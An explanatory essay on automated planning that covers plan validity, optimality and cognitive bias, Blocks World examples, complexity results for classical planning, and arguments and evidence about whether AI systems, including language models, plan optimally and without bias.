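# Whether AI systems can reliably produce optimal, formally correct and unbiased plans

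## What makes a plan valid, optimal or biased?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can choose a course of action before anyone carries it out. It goes back at least to 1959, when Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell created the General Problem Solver, which kept its knowledge of a problem separate from its method of solving it, as most planning research still does. In *What is Planning?*, an introductory University of Basel lecture, Helmert and Röger (2025) list Earth-observation satellites, greenhouses and simulated attacks on computer networks among the applications. Recently, researchers have also asked language models (neural networks trained on text) to write plans directly.

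People have often expected AI systems to find the best plan available, to produce provably correct plans, and to be free of the cognitive biases that mislead human planners. These claims are easy to confuse, and testing any of them requires precise definitions.

### Planning tasks and plans

A planning task is a formal description of a starting state, the available actions and a goal. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Formal Definition of Planning*, write it as Π = ⟨V, I, O, γ⟩. V is a finite set of true-or-false variables, such as "A is on B", and I gives the starting value of every variable. O is the set of actions, each with a precondition, an effect and a cost, and γ is a formula that must be true at the end. An action is applicable if its precondition holds in the current state. Applying it changes only the variables in its effect.

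The domain description is the part of a planning task that lists what each action requires and changes. Researchers usually write these tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which puts the domain description in one file and the particular objects, starting state and goal in another.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action can be applied when its turn comes and the goal is true after the last one. A plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning accepts only an optimal one. If a task has no valid plan, the correct answer in both cases is that none exists.

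Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" for taking the first option that reaches some level of aspiration. Planning researchers mostly drop this threshold. *Search Strategies* (2019), a set of university lecture slides, notes that they typically use the term for any non-optimal planning.

All of these definitions are relative to the domain description. If two blocks are glued together and the description omits the glue, a plan that separates them is still technically valid, but it will fail in practice. Classical planning, the simplest and most studied form, also assumes that every action has exactly one outcome, that the planner knows the whole starting state and that nobody else is acting. Where those assumptions are false, a plan's validity is weaker evidence that it will work.

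### Three blocks

Planning courses have long used toy blocks on a table to illustrate these ideas. A robot hand has four actions and can hold one block at a time. The table of actions follows the PDDL version in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which tested language models on such problems.

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty |
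| put-down x | hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x |
| stack x on y | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear |
| unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |

A block is clear when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. An earlier version of the same study (2023) gives the rules in plain English and sets each action to take one minute, so a plan takes as many minutes as it has steps.

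At the start, block C sits on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A plan that starts by picking up A to stack it on B is invalid at its first step, because A must be clear to be picked up and C is on top of it. No later action can repair the plan. A plan is also invalid if all its actions can be applied but it does not achieve the whole goal. Unstacking C from A, putting C down, picking up B and stacking it on C are four applicable actions, but they leave A on the table, so only half of the goal is met.

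The next plan does work. It comes from *Blocks World*, a set of lecture notes on planning.

| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | pick up A | B and C on the table, A in the hand |
| 4 | stack A on B | A on B, C on the table |
| 5 | unstack A from B | B and C on the table, A in the hand |
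| 6 | put down A | A, B and C on the table |
| 7 | pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 8 | stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| 9 | pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| 10 | stack A on B | A on B on C |

Every step is applicable and the goal holds at the end, so the plan is valid, at a cost of ten minutes. It is also plainly wasteful. Step 4 puts A onto B too early, while B still has to move, and steps 5 and 6 undo the work. The arrangement after step 6 is exactly the arrangement after step 2, so steps 3 to 6 can go. What remains is the optimal plan, with a cost of six: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. (That no plan of five steps or fewer exists is a further claim, and it needs its own proof.)

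Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who studied it in the 1970s. It caused trouble for planners that split a goal into parts and finished one part before starting the next. Such a planner produces the ten-step plan when it begins with "A on B". Beginning with "B on C" also takes at least ten steps, because the hand stacks B on C while C is still on A, and then has to remove both blocks to reach A. The shortest plan has to interleave the two parts.

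### Any plan, or the cheapest plan

A planner looking for any valid plan can stop when it reaches the goal. To find an optimal plan, it must also rule out every better plan, including plans it never wrote down. This is manageable with three blocks. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, count 13 ways to arrange three blocks on a table, and states in which the hand is holding a block add only nine more.

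Complexity theorists study how the work grows with larger tasks by turning each kind of planning into a yes-or-no question. In *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025), the question for satisficing planning is whether the task has a plan. For optimal planning, it is whether the task has a plan with a cost of at most K, where K is a number supplied with the task. In the three-block example, the answer to the second question is "no" for K = 5 and "yes" for K = 6.

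Theorists then sort such questions into classes:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check that quickly, even if finding the evidence takes far longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes.

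P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that the three classes are different, but nobody has proved it. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is among the hardest in PSPACE, in the sense that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. "NP-complete" means the same thing for NP. These results describe worst-case hardness, which is the difficulty of a problem's hardest instances, and a typical instance may be easier.

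### Two kinds of planner

A classical planner is a program that reads a formal planning task, searches the states that sequences of actions can reach, and returns a plan. Most classical planners guide the search with a search heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from a given state to the goal. Psychologists use "heuristic" differently, to mean a mental rule of thumb, often one that leads to bias. A search heuristic is a mathematical function, and some search heuristics have properties that support a proof of optimality.

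A language model, by contrast, writes out a plan token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and each token depends on the text so far. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several models by giving each one the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The model then had to write the whole plan without using other software. It may well work through alternatives in its intermediate text before it answers, but nothing in the procedure forces it to try them all or to check each precondition.

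A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Neither property is worth much alone. For example, a program that never returns anything is sound, because it never returns an invalid plan.

Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, describes forward search, which starts from the initial state and adds one applicable action after another, as both sound and complete. It is sound because it adds only applicable actions and stops only when the goal is true. It is complete because, if a solution exists, at least one possible sequence of choices leads to it. A working program therefore has to explore those choices systematically to keep this guarantee.

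However, completeness doesn't guarantee that a planner will find a plan soon enough to be useful. Corrêa and colleagues gave three leading classical planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task, and the best solved 234 of 360 tasks.

Language models have neither guarantee. A model can return a plan with an impossible step, and it can fail to find a plan that exists. A model's claim that a task is impossible is also not proof, whereas a classical planner proves that no plan exists if it searches every reachable state without meeting the goal. To remove invalid plans, Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL, a validator (a program that checks whether a plan is valid), and discarded those that failed. A model and a validator together are sound with respect to the domain description, but they are still not complete, because the validator can only reject plans and cannot find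 one that the model missed.

### Cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated norm. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, an essay on the science of reasoning, gives the usual norms as logic and probability theory for beliefs and decision theory for actions. In standard decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, which is the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes.

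Four biases matter particularly for planning.

- Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to a number that came up beforehand, even an irrelevant one.
- The sunk cost fallacy is to treat money or effort that is already gone as a reason to continue.
- Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that favours an existing belief, or to give such evidence too much weight.
- The planning fallacy is to underestimate how long a project will take or how much it will cost, even when similar projects have overrun.

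The blocks example illustrates sunk cost. After step 4 of the ten-step plan, A is on B, and putting it there has taken two minutes. The hand must now take A off again to reach the goal. A planner that left A in place because of those two minutes would never finish the tower.

An error must be systematic to count as bias. Someone who overestimates half of all costs and underestimates the other half, with no pattern, is inaccurate but not biased. A single plan can therefore rarely reveal a bias. To detect anchoring, for instance, an experimenter has to vary an irrelevant number while holding everything else fixed, and check whether the estimates change with it.

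Calling a system "biased" tells the reader little unless the norm is also explicit, because there is more than one candidate. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) finds no unified definition of a rational agent in the field. Some accounts define a rational decision as the one with the best outcome, and others as one that reaches a good outcome as quickly as possible. A planner that quickly settles for the ten-step plan fails the first standard but may meet the second.

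### How the claims come apart

An optimal plan is always valid by definition, but a plan can be valid without being optimal, as the ten-step plan shows. Whether a plan is unbiased is a separate question from both.

For example, a company needs a piece of software and can either build it new or adapt an old program. In the domain description, the manager estimates six weeks for the new build and eight for the adaptation. A classical planner returns "build it new" and correctly proves that, given these estimates, no valid plan takes less time. But if comparable new builds have taken eleven weeks on average, and the estimate for the adaptation is about right, the manager has committed the planning fallacy. The plan is optimal for the manager's estimates but will probably take three weeks longer than the alternative.

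The error leads the planner to pick the wrong option because it is uneven. If the manager had underestimated both options by the same proportion, their order would have stayed the same and the planner would have picked the right one, with only the promised date wrong.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe two ways human bias gets into a system. A system that learns statistically from human data can absorb the biases in those data. A system that follows explicit rules does not generally show the same biases, but the people who write the rules can introduce their own. The manager's six weeks is an example of the second. Checking the search program would not have caught it, because the program was working properly.

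Unbiased judgment does not guarantee a valid or optimal plan either. A planner whose errors follow no pattern may be unbiased and still occasionally try to lift a block from under another. A biased reasoner can also reach an optimal plan by luck. Someone who sticks with a project because of the money already spent will be right whenever continuing is also the cheapest option. Validity and optimality are properties of a plan, measured against a domain description, while bias is a property of the judgments behind the plan and shows up only over many cases.

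### What "reliably" adds

A planner's reliability depends on how often it produces such plans and on which tasks. One correct solution to the three-block problem is not enough to establish either, especially because the problem has been in textbooks for decades.

A model's success rate can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 of 360 tasks, or 68 per cent. It solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, but only 15 of 45 from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Either of these two results alone would be misleading, and the overall rate depends on how many tasks of each kind the researchers included. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the figures do not show how often it would succeed on repeated attempts at the same task.

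How often a planner must succeed depends on its use. A planner that returns a valid plan 99 times in 100 has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent tasks without a failure. A proof of soundness covers every task that meets its assumptions, including tasks nobody has tried, while a measured success rate applies only to tasks like the ones in the sample.

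## Why was AI expected to plan optimally and without bias?

The expectation that AI would plan better than people predates today's language models. Its main advocates wrote about hypothetical future systems, so they had no success rates to cite. They argued from how such systems would be built and from what happens to an agent that reasons badly.

### Who expected it, and how strongly

Steve Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008) makes the boldest claim. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that persist unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive towards rationality. A system that can improve itself will come to write its goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and will then try to "approximate rational economic behavior". In a talk on the paper, published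 as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro qualified this by saying that the system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, was more cautious. He surveyed the advantages a digital mind might have over people, such as faster hardware and the ability to copy itself, and listed human handicaps it could lack. He wrote that an artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a person's) "might never have the biases in the first place", whereas a human mind copied into software would have to edit them out. He thought a digital mind could potentially overcome "most if not all" human biases, but he called the extent of these advantages an open question. He mentioned proof only in passing, suggesting that a mind about to modify itself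 might try to prove formally that the change would leave its goals intact.

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to the computer scientist Toby Walsh, Yampolskiy lists "near-optimal rationality (if not relying on heuristics)" among the advantages that may allow an AI to improve itself repeatedly. He does not develop the point, which he credits to *Intelligence explosion: Evidence and import*, a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon.

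Writers on management have made broader claims about systems already in use. Felin and Holweg's *Theory Is All You Need* quotes Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist known for his research on cognitive biases, as saying in 2018 that "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* describes a "widespread faith" among organisations that AI necessarily produces better decisions because it processes more data and computes more efficiently than people do. Jemielniak is criticising this belief, but if his account is accurate, the belief is stronger than the earlier claims, which used the word "might" and included conditions about cost and heuristics.

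Three separate arguments run through these statements, and they would establish different things.

| Argument | What it would support if it worked |
|---|---|
| A machine has no evolutionary history | Freedom from the biases that evolution gave people |
| An agent that others can exploit has reason to repair itself | Consistent choices, and plans that are optimal by the agent's own values and beliefs |
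| A machine computes and proves where people guess | Optimal and correct plans, relative to a domain description |

### Machines did not evolve

Sotala traces human bias to several sources. People use mental shortcuts that suited an earlier environment or save effort. For example, someone estimating a company's growth over the next five years may instead answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, and overlook reasons for the growth to stop. People also tend to imagine other minds, including gods and computers, as if they were human, which Sotala calls "human-centric" bias. And they may have evolved to hold socially useful beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. A person who is sure of success, for instance, finds it easier to recruit allies. A machine that did not evolve would have no inherited reason to think in any of these ways.

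However, a bias can have more than one cause, so removing one cause may not remove the bias. Sotala himself names limited computing power as another cause. He cites a finding by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West that more intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were), and takes it as a sign that computational limits cause some errors. Computers also have limited time and memory, so this evidence suggests that more computing power would reduce such biases, but gives no reason to expect it to eliminate them. A machine could also have blind spots of its own. Sotala notes that an artificial general intelligence may start without an efficient model of human behavior, which would seriously handicap it in planning anything that involves people.

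The argument also assumes that engineers build the mind from scratch. Sotala was writing about systems that might have "little or no resemblance to the human psyche", but developers train language models on human writing. Felin and Holweg put the amount at about 13 trillion tokens for models of early 2024. A model can pick up human biases from that writing without an evolutionary history of its own.

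The economist Robin Hanson was an early dissenter. His book *Age of Em* lists fifteen reasons to doubt that a single AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Two of these reasons are that many human "biases" are "useful adaptations to social complexity" and that "we expect very smart AI to still display many biases". If the first is right, an AI that has to bargain and cooperate with others could develop similar biases for similar reasons. But Hanson offers no evidence for either claim in that passage, so the second is only an informed critic's forecast. Muehlhauser, who had co-written the 2012 chapter on the other side, agreed with a reader that the passage's tone is more confident than its citations justify.

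Even if this argument succeeded completely, it would not establish two of the three claims, because unbiased judgment does not guarantee a valid or optimal plan.

### Exploitable agents have reason to repair themselves

Omohundro's argument rests on the expected utility theorem from economics. As he states it, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility (the average utility of possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) and must revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Otherwise it can be exploited, meaning it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values.

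His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller goes from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and is ready to set off again. If each trip costs a dollar, the traveller spends three dollars on every circuit and gains nothing.

Some cognitive biases create the same weakness. Suppose anchoring leads a purchasing program to value a machine at £100 after it processes a high but irrelevant number, and at £60 after a low one. A trader can supply the high number and sell the program the machine for £90, then supply the low number and buy the machine back for £70, leaving the program £20 worse off.

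Rivals and natural selection remove only the flaws that somebody is currently exploiting, but Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for every possible vulnerability in advance.

If the argument worked, it would rule out this kind of anchoring but not the planning fallacy. The manager who underestimated the new software build may have consistent preferences but a false belief. A better-informed rival could expect to win bets against the manager but could not guarantee it. Updating by Bayes' rule should eventually correct the estimate, provided the manager sees evidence from finished projects and did not initially give the correct estimate zero probability.

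Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined the argument in detail and rejected it. The mathematics requires an agent's preferences to meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.
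- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting some third option instead.

An agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity behaves as if it maximises expected utility. To show that an AI would meet these four conditions, one has to show that breaking any of them exposes it to a guaranteed loss. Bales finds arguments of this kind for the first three but none for continuity. An agent that breaks continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, or any smaller one. This behaviour is strange but doesn't guarantee a loss. Bales thinks this gap may be repairable, for example by treating continuity as a simplifying assumption.

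It is less clear that an AI would find full immunity worth having. A flaw in its preferences does harm only if circumstances happen to trigger it or if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. A perfectly consistent agent can still lose to fraud, threats or a rival with better information. Immunity would also take engineering effort that could go into something else, such as a better understanding of financial markets. And applying expected utility theory in full is computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in fine detail.

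Bales also points to company boards. Suppose a board has three directors. Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Y to Z to X, and Carol prefers Z to X to Y. Each director's preferences are consistent, but majority votes favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which is the Memphis problem again. Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards still decide by majority vote. Presumably this weakness rarely does them much harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh it.

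Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh reached a similar view in *AI prediction case study 5*. They accept that an AI could become a utility maximiser in the way Omohundro describes, but find that the claim that it "very likely would" needs further assumptions. They note that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't repeatedly lose money to the same blatant trick, and that an AI that lost equally little would be under little pressure to change. They also observe that many people make no effort to become more rational. One reader of their post replied that this is no counterexample, because rationality is a means to other things and an agent may sensibly trade some of it for pleasure. The reply seems right, but it also implies that a sensible agent may stop well short of full rationality.

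Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems towards more consistent behaviour, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. That would give some protection against the anchoring trade, but much less assurance about an estimate for a one-off project, where nobody is trading against the planner.

Consistency also would not make a plan optimal for the person who asked for it, because "optimal" here means best by the agent's own values and beliefs, and either may differ from the user's. Bales points out, as do Armstrong and colleagues, that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function is strange enough.

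### Machines calculate where people guess

Only the argument from calculation bears directly on whether plans are valid and optimal. A computer can work through millions of possibilities and keep an exact record of those it has ruled out, whereas people can hold only a few in mind.

Good evidence supports this expectation for well-defined problems. Yampolskiy mentions checkers, which researchers have solved completely, so greater intelligence could not improve on the solution. Sotala cites a report in which American presidential science advisers found that performance on a benchmark production-planning model improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

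But a planner can compute an exact answer only if it has enough time and memory. Yampolskiy's own paper includes the point that, if complexity classes such as P and NP are different, some kinds of problem "will always remain only approximately solvable". His condition for near-optimal rationality, "if not relying on heuristics", is therefore hard to meet. A planner that can't compute an exact answer has to take shortcuts, and some shortcuts give up the guarantee of optimality. How much this matters in practice is disputed.

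The argument also applies only to programs that search and prove, as classical planners do. Being software does not give a language model the same guarantees.

### Decisions without fixed rules

The rules of checkers settle which moves are legal and what counts as winning. In most organisations, people have to define the problem before anyone can solve it. Jemielniak's main objection is that AI systems "begin with a fixed problem definition and optimize within it".

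He gives the example of a widely used American health-care algorithm, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It was supposed to identify the patients who most needed extra care, but its designers used the cost of treatment as a stand-in for need. Historically, less had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm systematically underestimated their needs, and better optimisation would have reproduced the error.

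Jemielniak adds that AI systems cannot question whether someone has framed the problem correctly. This is true of classical planners, which take the goal and the domain description as given, but not of all AI systems, since a user can ask a language model to criticise the goal.

Felin and Holweg argue that AI has difficulty producing new ideas because it predicts from past data, while people form theories about what might be possible and then look for data to test them. The Wright brothers, for example, divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and used these to decide which experiments to run. Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything published up to then. They argue that its output would have contradicted Galileo, because most of those texts placed the Earth at the centre of the universe.

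The thought experiment is less damaging than it looks because it compares a typical model with an exceptional human. Most educated people in 1633 had learned from the same texts and also thought Galileo was wrong. Felin and Holweg were also writing about the systems of early 2024, and they accept that later ones might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe. Even a system that learns to reframe problems well will need evidence from outside its domain description that the new framing is right.

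## How hard is it to find the best plan?

Machines might be able to calculate the best plan where people have to guess, but only if the calculation can finish. A planning task that fits on one page can involve 100 true-or-false facts, which gives 2^100 possible states, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion states every second would need about 4 × 10^13 years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe, and each additional fact would double the time.

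Many of those combinations may be impossible. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) describes the three-block problem with 12 facts. That gives 4,096 combinations, but only 13 possible arrangements of the blocks. The number of arrangements grows quickly as blocks are added, from 501 for five blocks to 4,596,553 for nine, according to *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling* (Rintanen, 2016).

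Size alone doesn't make a problem hard. Twenty books can stand on a shelf in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, yet a librarian can alphabetize them in a few minutes without trying most of those orders. But complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no planner can skip nearly all the states on every task.

### Planning is PSPACE-complete

Bylander proved that deciding whether a planning task has any plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE.

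The hardness half of the proof uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, a head that sits over one cell, an internal state and a fixed list of rules. A typical rule is "in state q1, on reading u, write v, move right and switch to state q2". The machine accepts its input if it reaches an accepting state. For every problem in PSPACE, some Turing machine solves it on a tape no longer than a fixed power of the input's length.

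Such a machine and its input can become a planning task. Helmert and Röger give a compact version of the construction:

1. The facts describe the machine: which symbol each cell contains, where the head is and which internal state the machine is in.
2. The starting state describes the tape with the input written on it.
3. Each combination of a rule and a cell becomes one action. Its precondition is that the rule applies at that cell, and its effect is whatever the rule does.
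4. The goal is that the machine is in its accepting state.

In Rintanen's example, the first action requires cell 1 to contain u, the head to be at cell 1 and the machine to be in state q1. It replaces u with v, moves the head to cell 2 and changes the state to q2. Each later action simulates one more step of the machine, so the plan records the whole computation, and a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts.

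The translation is quick because the number of actions is only the number of rules times the number of cells. So anyone with a fast planning method could quickly solve every problem in PSPACE by first translating it into a planning task.

In these tasks the planner never has to choose between actions, because the machine follows fixed rules and so at most one action is applicable in any state the plan reaches. The tasks are still hard because the machine may run for an exponential number of steps before it accepts, and nobody knows a general way to find out early how an arbitrary computation will end.

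The other half of the proof describes a method that needs little memory, using a hypothetical program that always guesses correctly. The program guesses an action, checks that the action is applicable, works out the next state and discards the previous one. It repeats this until the goal is true. If there is a cost limit, the program subtracts each action's cost from the amount remaining and stops if the next action would exceed it.

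This program stores only the current state and a counter. With n facts, the counter never has to go beyond 2^n steps, because a longer plan must visit some state twice, and the steps between the two visits can be cut. Steps 3 to 6 of the ten-step block plan were a loop of this kind. The counter therefore needs only about n binary digits.

Real programs cannot guess perfectly, but the computer scientist Walter Savitch proved that an ordinary program can do the same job with at most the square of the memory. To check whether state S can lead to state T in at most N steps, the program tries every possible state as a halfway point. For each one, it checks whether S can lead to the halfway point in at most N/2 steps, and the halfway point to T in at most another N/2. It splits each of those checks the same way until only single steps remain.

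For 100 facts, 100 halvings bring 2^100 steps down to one. The program remembers a few states at each level, which fits in a few kilobytes. However, its running time could reach about 2^10,100 checks, far more than listing all the states would take. Most practical planners instead fill their memory with states they have already seen, to avoid repeating work. Bäckström and Jonsson (2016), in *Upper and Lower Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, calculate that a standard shortest-path method finds the shortest plan in time that grows roughly as 4^n, because n facts give 2^n states, which can have up to 4^n connections between them.

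Bylander's theorem implies that no program can solve every planning task in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE. This holds whether a programmer designed the planner's methods or the planner learned them.

Rintanen points out that choosing only the next action and working out the rest later does not make planning easier in the worst case. Any task can be extended with an opening choice between attempting the goal in the normal way and taking a fallback that certainly works but costs more than any sensible plan. The right first action is to attempt the goal if the original task has a plan and to take the fallback if it doesn't, so choosing that action correctly is as hard as deciding whether such a plan exists.

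### Some shortest plans are too long to write down

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, n discs of different sizes stand on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole tower to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

Before the largest disc can move, all the others must be on the spare peg. Then they must all move again, onto the largest disc. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2^n − 1 moves.

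The shortest plan for the Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs has about 1.8 × 10^19 moves. A program that printed a billion moves a second would need about 585 years to print them all, although the description of the task grows by only a few lines for each extra disc. No improvement in search could help, because the plan itself is too long. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) shows that the same thing happens with blocks if they vary in size, no block may sit on a smaller one, and the table has room for only a few stacks.

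The Towers of Hanoi always has a solution, a formula gives its length, and a short rule determines which disc to move next. With many discs, though, the full list of moves is too long to write out. *Complexity Results for SAS+ Planning* (Bäckström and Nebel, 1995) treats deciding whether a plan exists and producing one as separate problems, because the first can be easy when the second is not.

Planning in general is also hard partly because plans can be long. Deciding whether a task has a plan no longer than some fixed power of the task's size is NP-complete, and so probably easier than the general question, which is PSPACE-complete, as Haslum and Jonsson (1999) note in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*. A plan within that limit is the short evidence that NP requires, and a validator can check it quickly.

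### Any plan and the best plan

In general, finding any plan and finding the lowest-cost plan belong to the same complexity class. A method that can decide whether there is a plan with a cost of at most K can also decide whether there is any plan, because K can be set high enough to allow every plan without loops. For example, the four-action version of the three-block problem has 16 facts, so a plan without loops has at most 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 steps. If each action takes one minute, K = 65,535 is high enough. Conversely, the guessing method already handles a cost limit, so deciding whether there is a plan within that limit is also in PSPACE.

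But this equality concerns the hardest tasks across all possible domains. Within one domain, finding an optimal plan can be much harder than finding a plan that merely reaches the goal.

The classic case is rearranging stacks of blocks. Gupta and Nau study a version in which moving a block is a single action. (Here it takes two, one to lift the block and one to set it down, so the plans are twice as long and equally hard to find.) Finding some plan is trivial. A planner can put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up, moving no block more than twice.

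They also give a better method, which repeats three steps in order of preference:

1. If a block can go straight to its final position on another block, move it there.
2. Otherwise, if a block in the wrong place can stay on the table without conflicting with the goal, put it on the table.
3. Otherwise, pick any movable block that is in the wrong place and put it on the table for now.

The resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one, because every block that starts in the wrong place has to move at least once in any plan, and this method moves it at most twice. The running time grows no faster than the cube of the task's size.

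Only the third step can waste a move. The planner reaches it when blocks are in a "deadlock". For example, A stands on C and B stands on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Each block is where the other needs to go, so one has to go on the table first, which takes an extra move.

With one deadlock, it hardly matters which block is moved to the table, but deadlocks can overlap, and moving the right block may break several at once. Choosing the block that breaks the most deadlocks can still lead to a longer plan. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, putting block J on the table breaks three deadlocks, whereas putting A, D or G there breaks only two. But A, D and G all have to go on the table anyway, and moving those three also breaks every deadlock involving J. The best plan takes 15 moves, and every plan that puts J on the table takes at least 16.

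Gupta and Nau prove that finding the shortest block plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. They start from the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether deleting at most k arrows can remove all the loops from a network of one-way arrows. They translate each network into a block task in which breaking every deadlock with k extra moves corresponds to deleting k arrows.

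When Gupta and Nau asked several prominent planning researchers how hard it is to find an optimal blocks-world plan when the goal specifies every block's position, some thought it obviously easy and others obviously difficult. The three-block Sussman anomaly contains no deadlock, and the simple method solves it optimally.

The gap can be wider still. *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning* (Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw, 2013) studies tasks in which the dependencies between variables form no loops and each variable can get from any of its values to any other. Deciding whether such a task has a plan is in P. A planner can set the variables one at a time, starting with those that no other variable depends on, so that later changes don't disturb them. But deciding whether the task has a plan of at most K steps is PSPACE-complete.

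### What makes planning easy

If planning in general is too hard, one remedy is to allow only simpler kinds of task. Bylander worked out how simple they would have to be. In the table, a positive precondition requires a fact to be true, and the effects include any facts that become true or false.

| Limit on the task | Any plan | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
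| At most two preconditions, both positive, and two effects per action | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Actions never make a fact false | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Positive preconditions only, and one effect per action | in P | NP-complete |
| Actions have no preconditions | in P | NP-complete |
| At most one precondition per action, and a fixed number of goals | in P | in P |

If no action ever makes a fact false, plans stay short, because each useful action adds a fact and there are only n facts to add. Planning remains hard because an action may require some fact to be false, so adding the wrong fact can make the goal unreachable. Even without preconditions, finding the shortest plan is hard because one action may achieve several goals, and the planner has to choose the smallest set of actions that achieves them all.

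Very few useful domain descriptions meet the limits that put planning in P. Even picking up a block exceeds them, with three preconditions and four effects. Bylander observes that a slightly modified block domain fits the fourth row, which agrees with the result that some plan for a block problem is always easy to find. He also shows that if a domain description includes rules of inference, such as "if A and B are true, then C is true", planning can be PSPACE-complete even when every action has no preconditions and only one effect.

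Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* that nobody knows whether planning is NP-complete when every action has one precondition and one effect. This kind of planning is known to be NP-hard.

Bäckström and Nebel looked for limits that would suit industrial control, where a program has to switch machinery on and off in the right order. Among the combinations they examined, the most general one that allows a planner to find shortest plans in polynomial time has three conditions:

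- For each value a variable can take, at most one action can produce it.
- Each action changes only one variable.
- If several actions need the same variable to have a certain value but do not change it, they all need the same value. For example, no two actions may need the same light to be on and off respectively.

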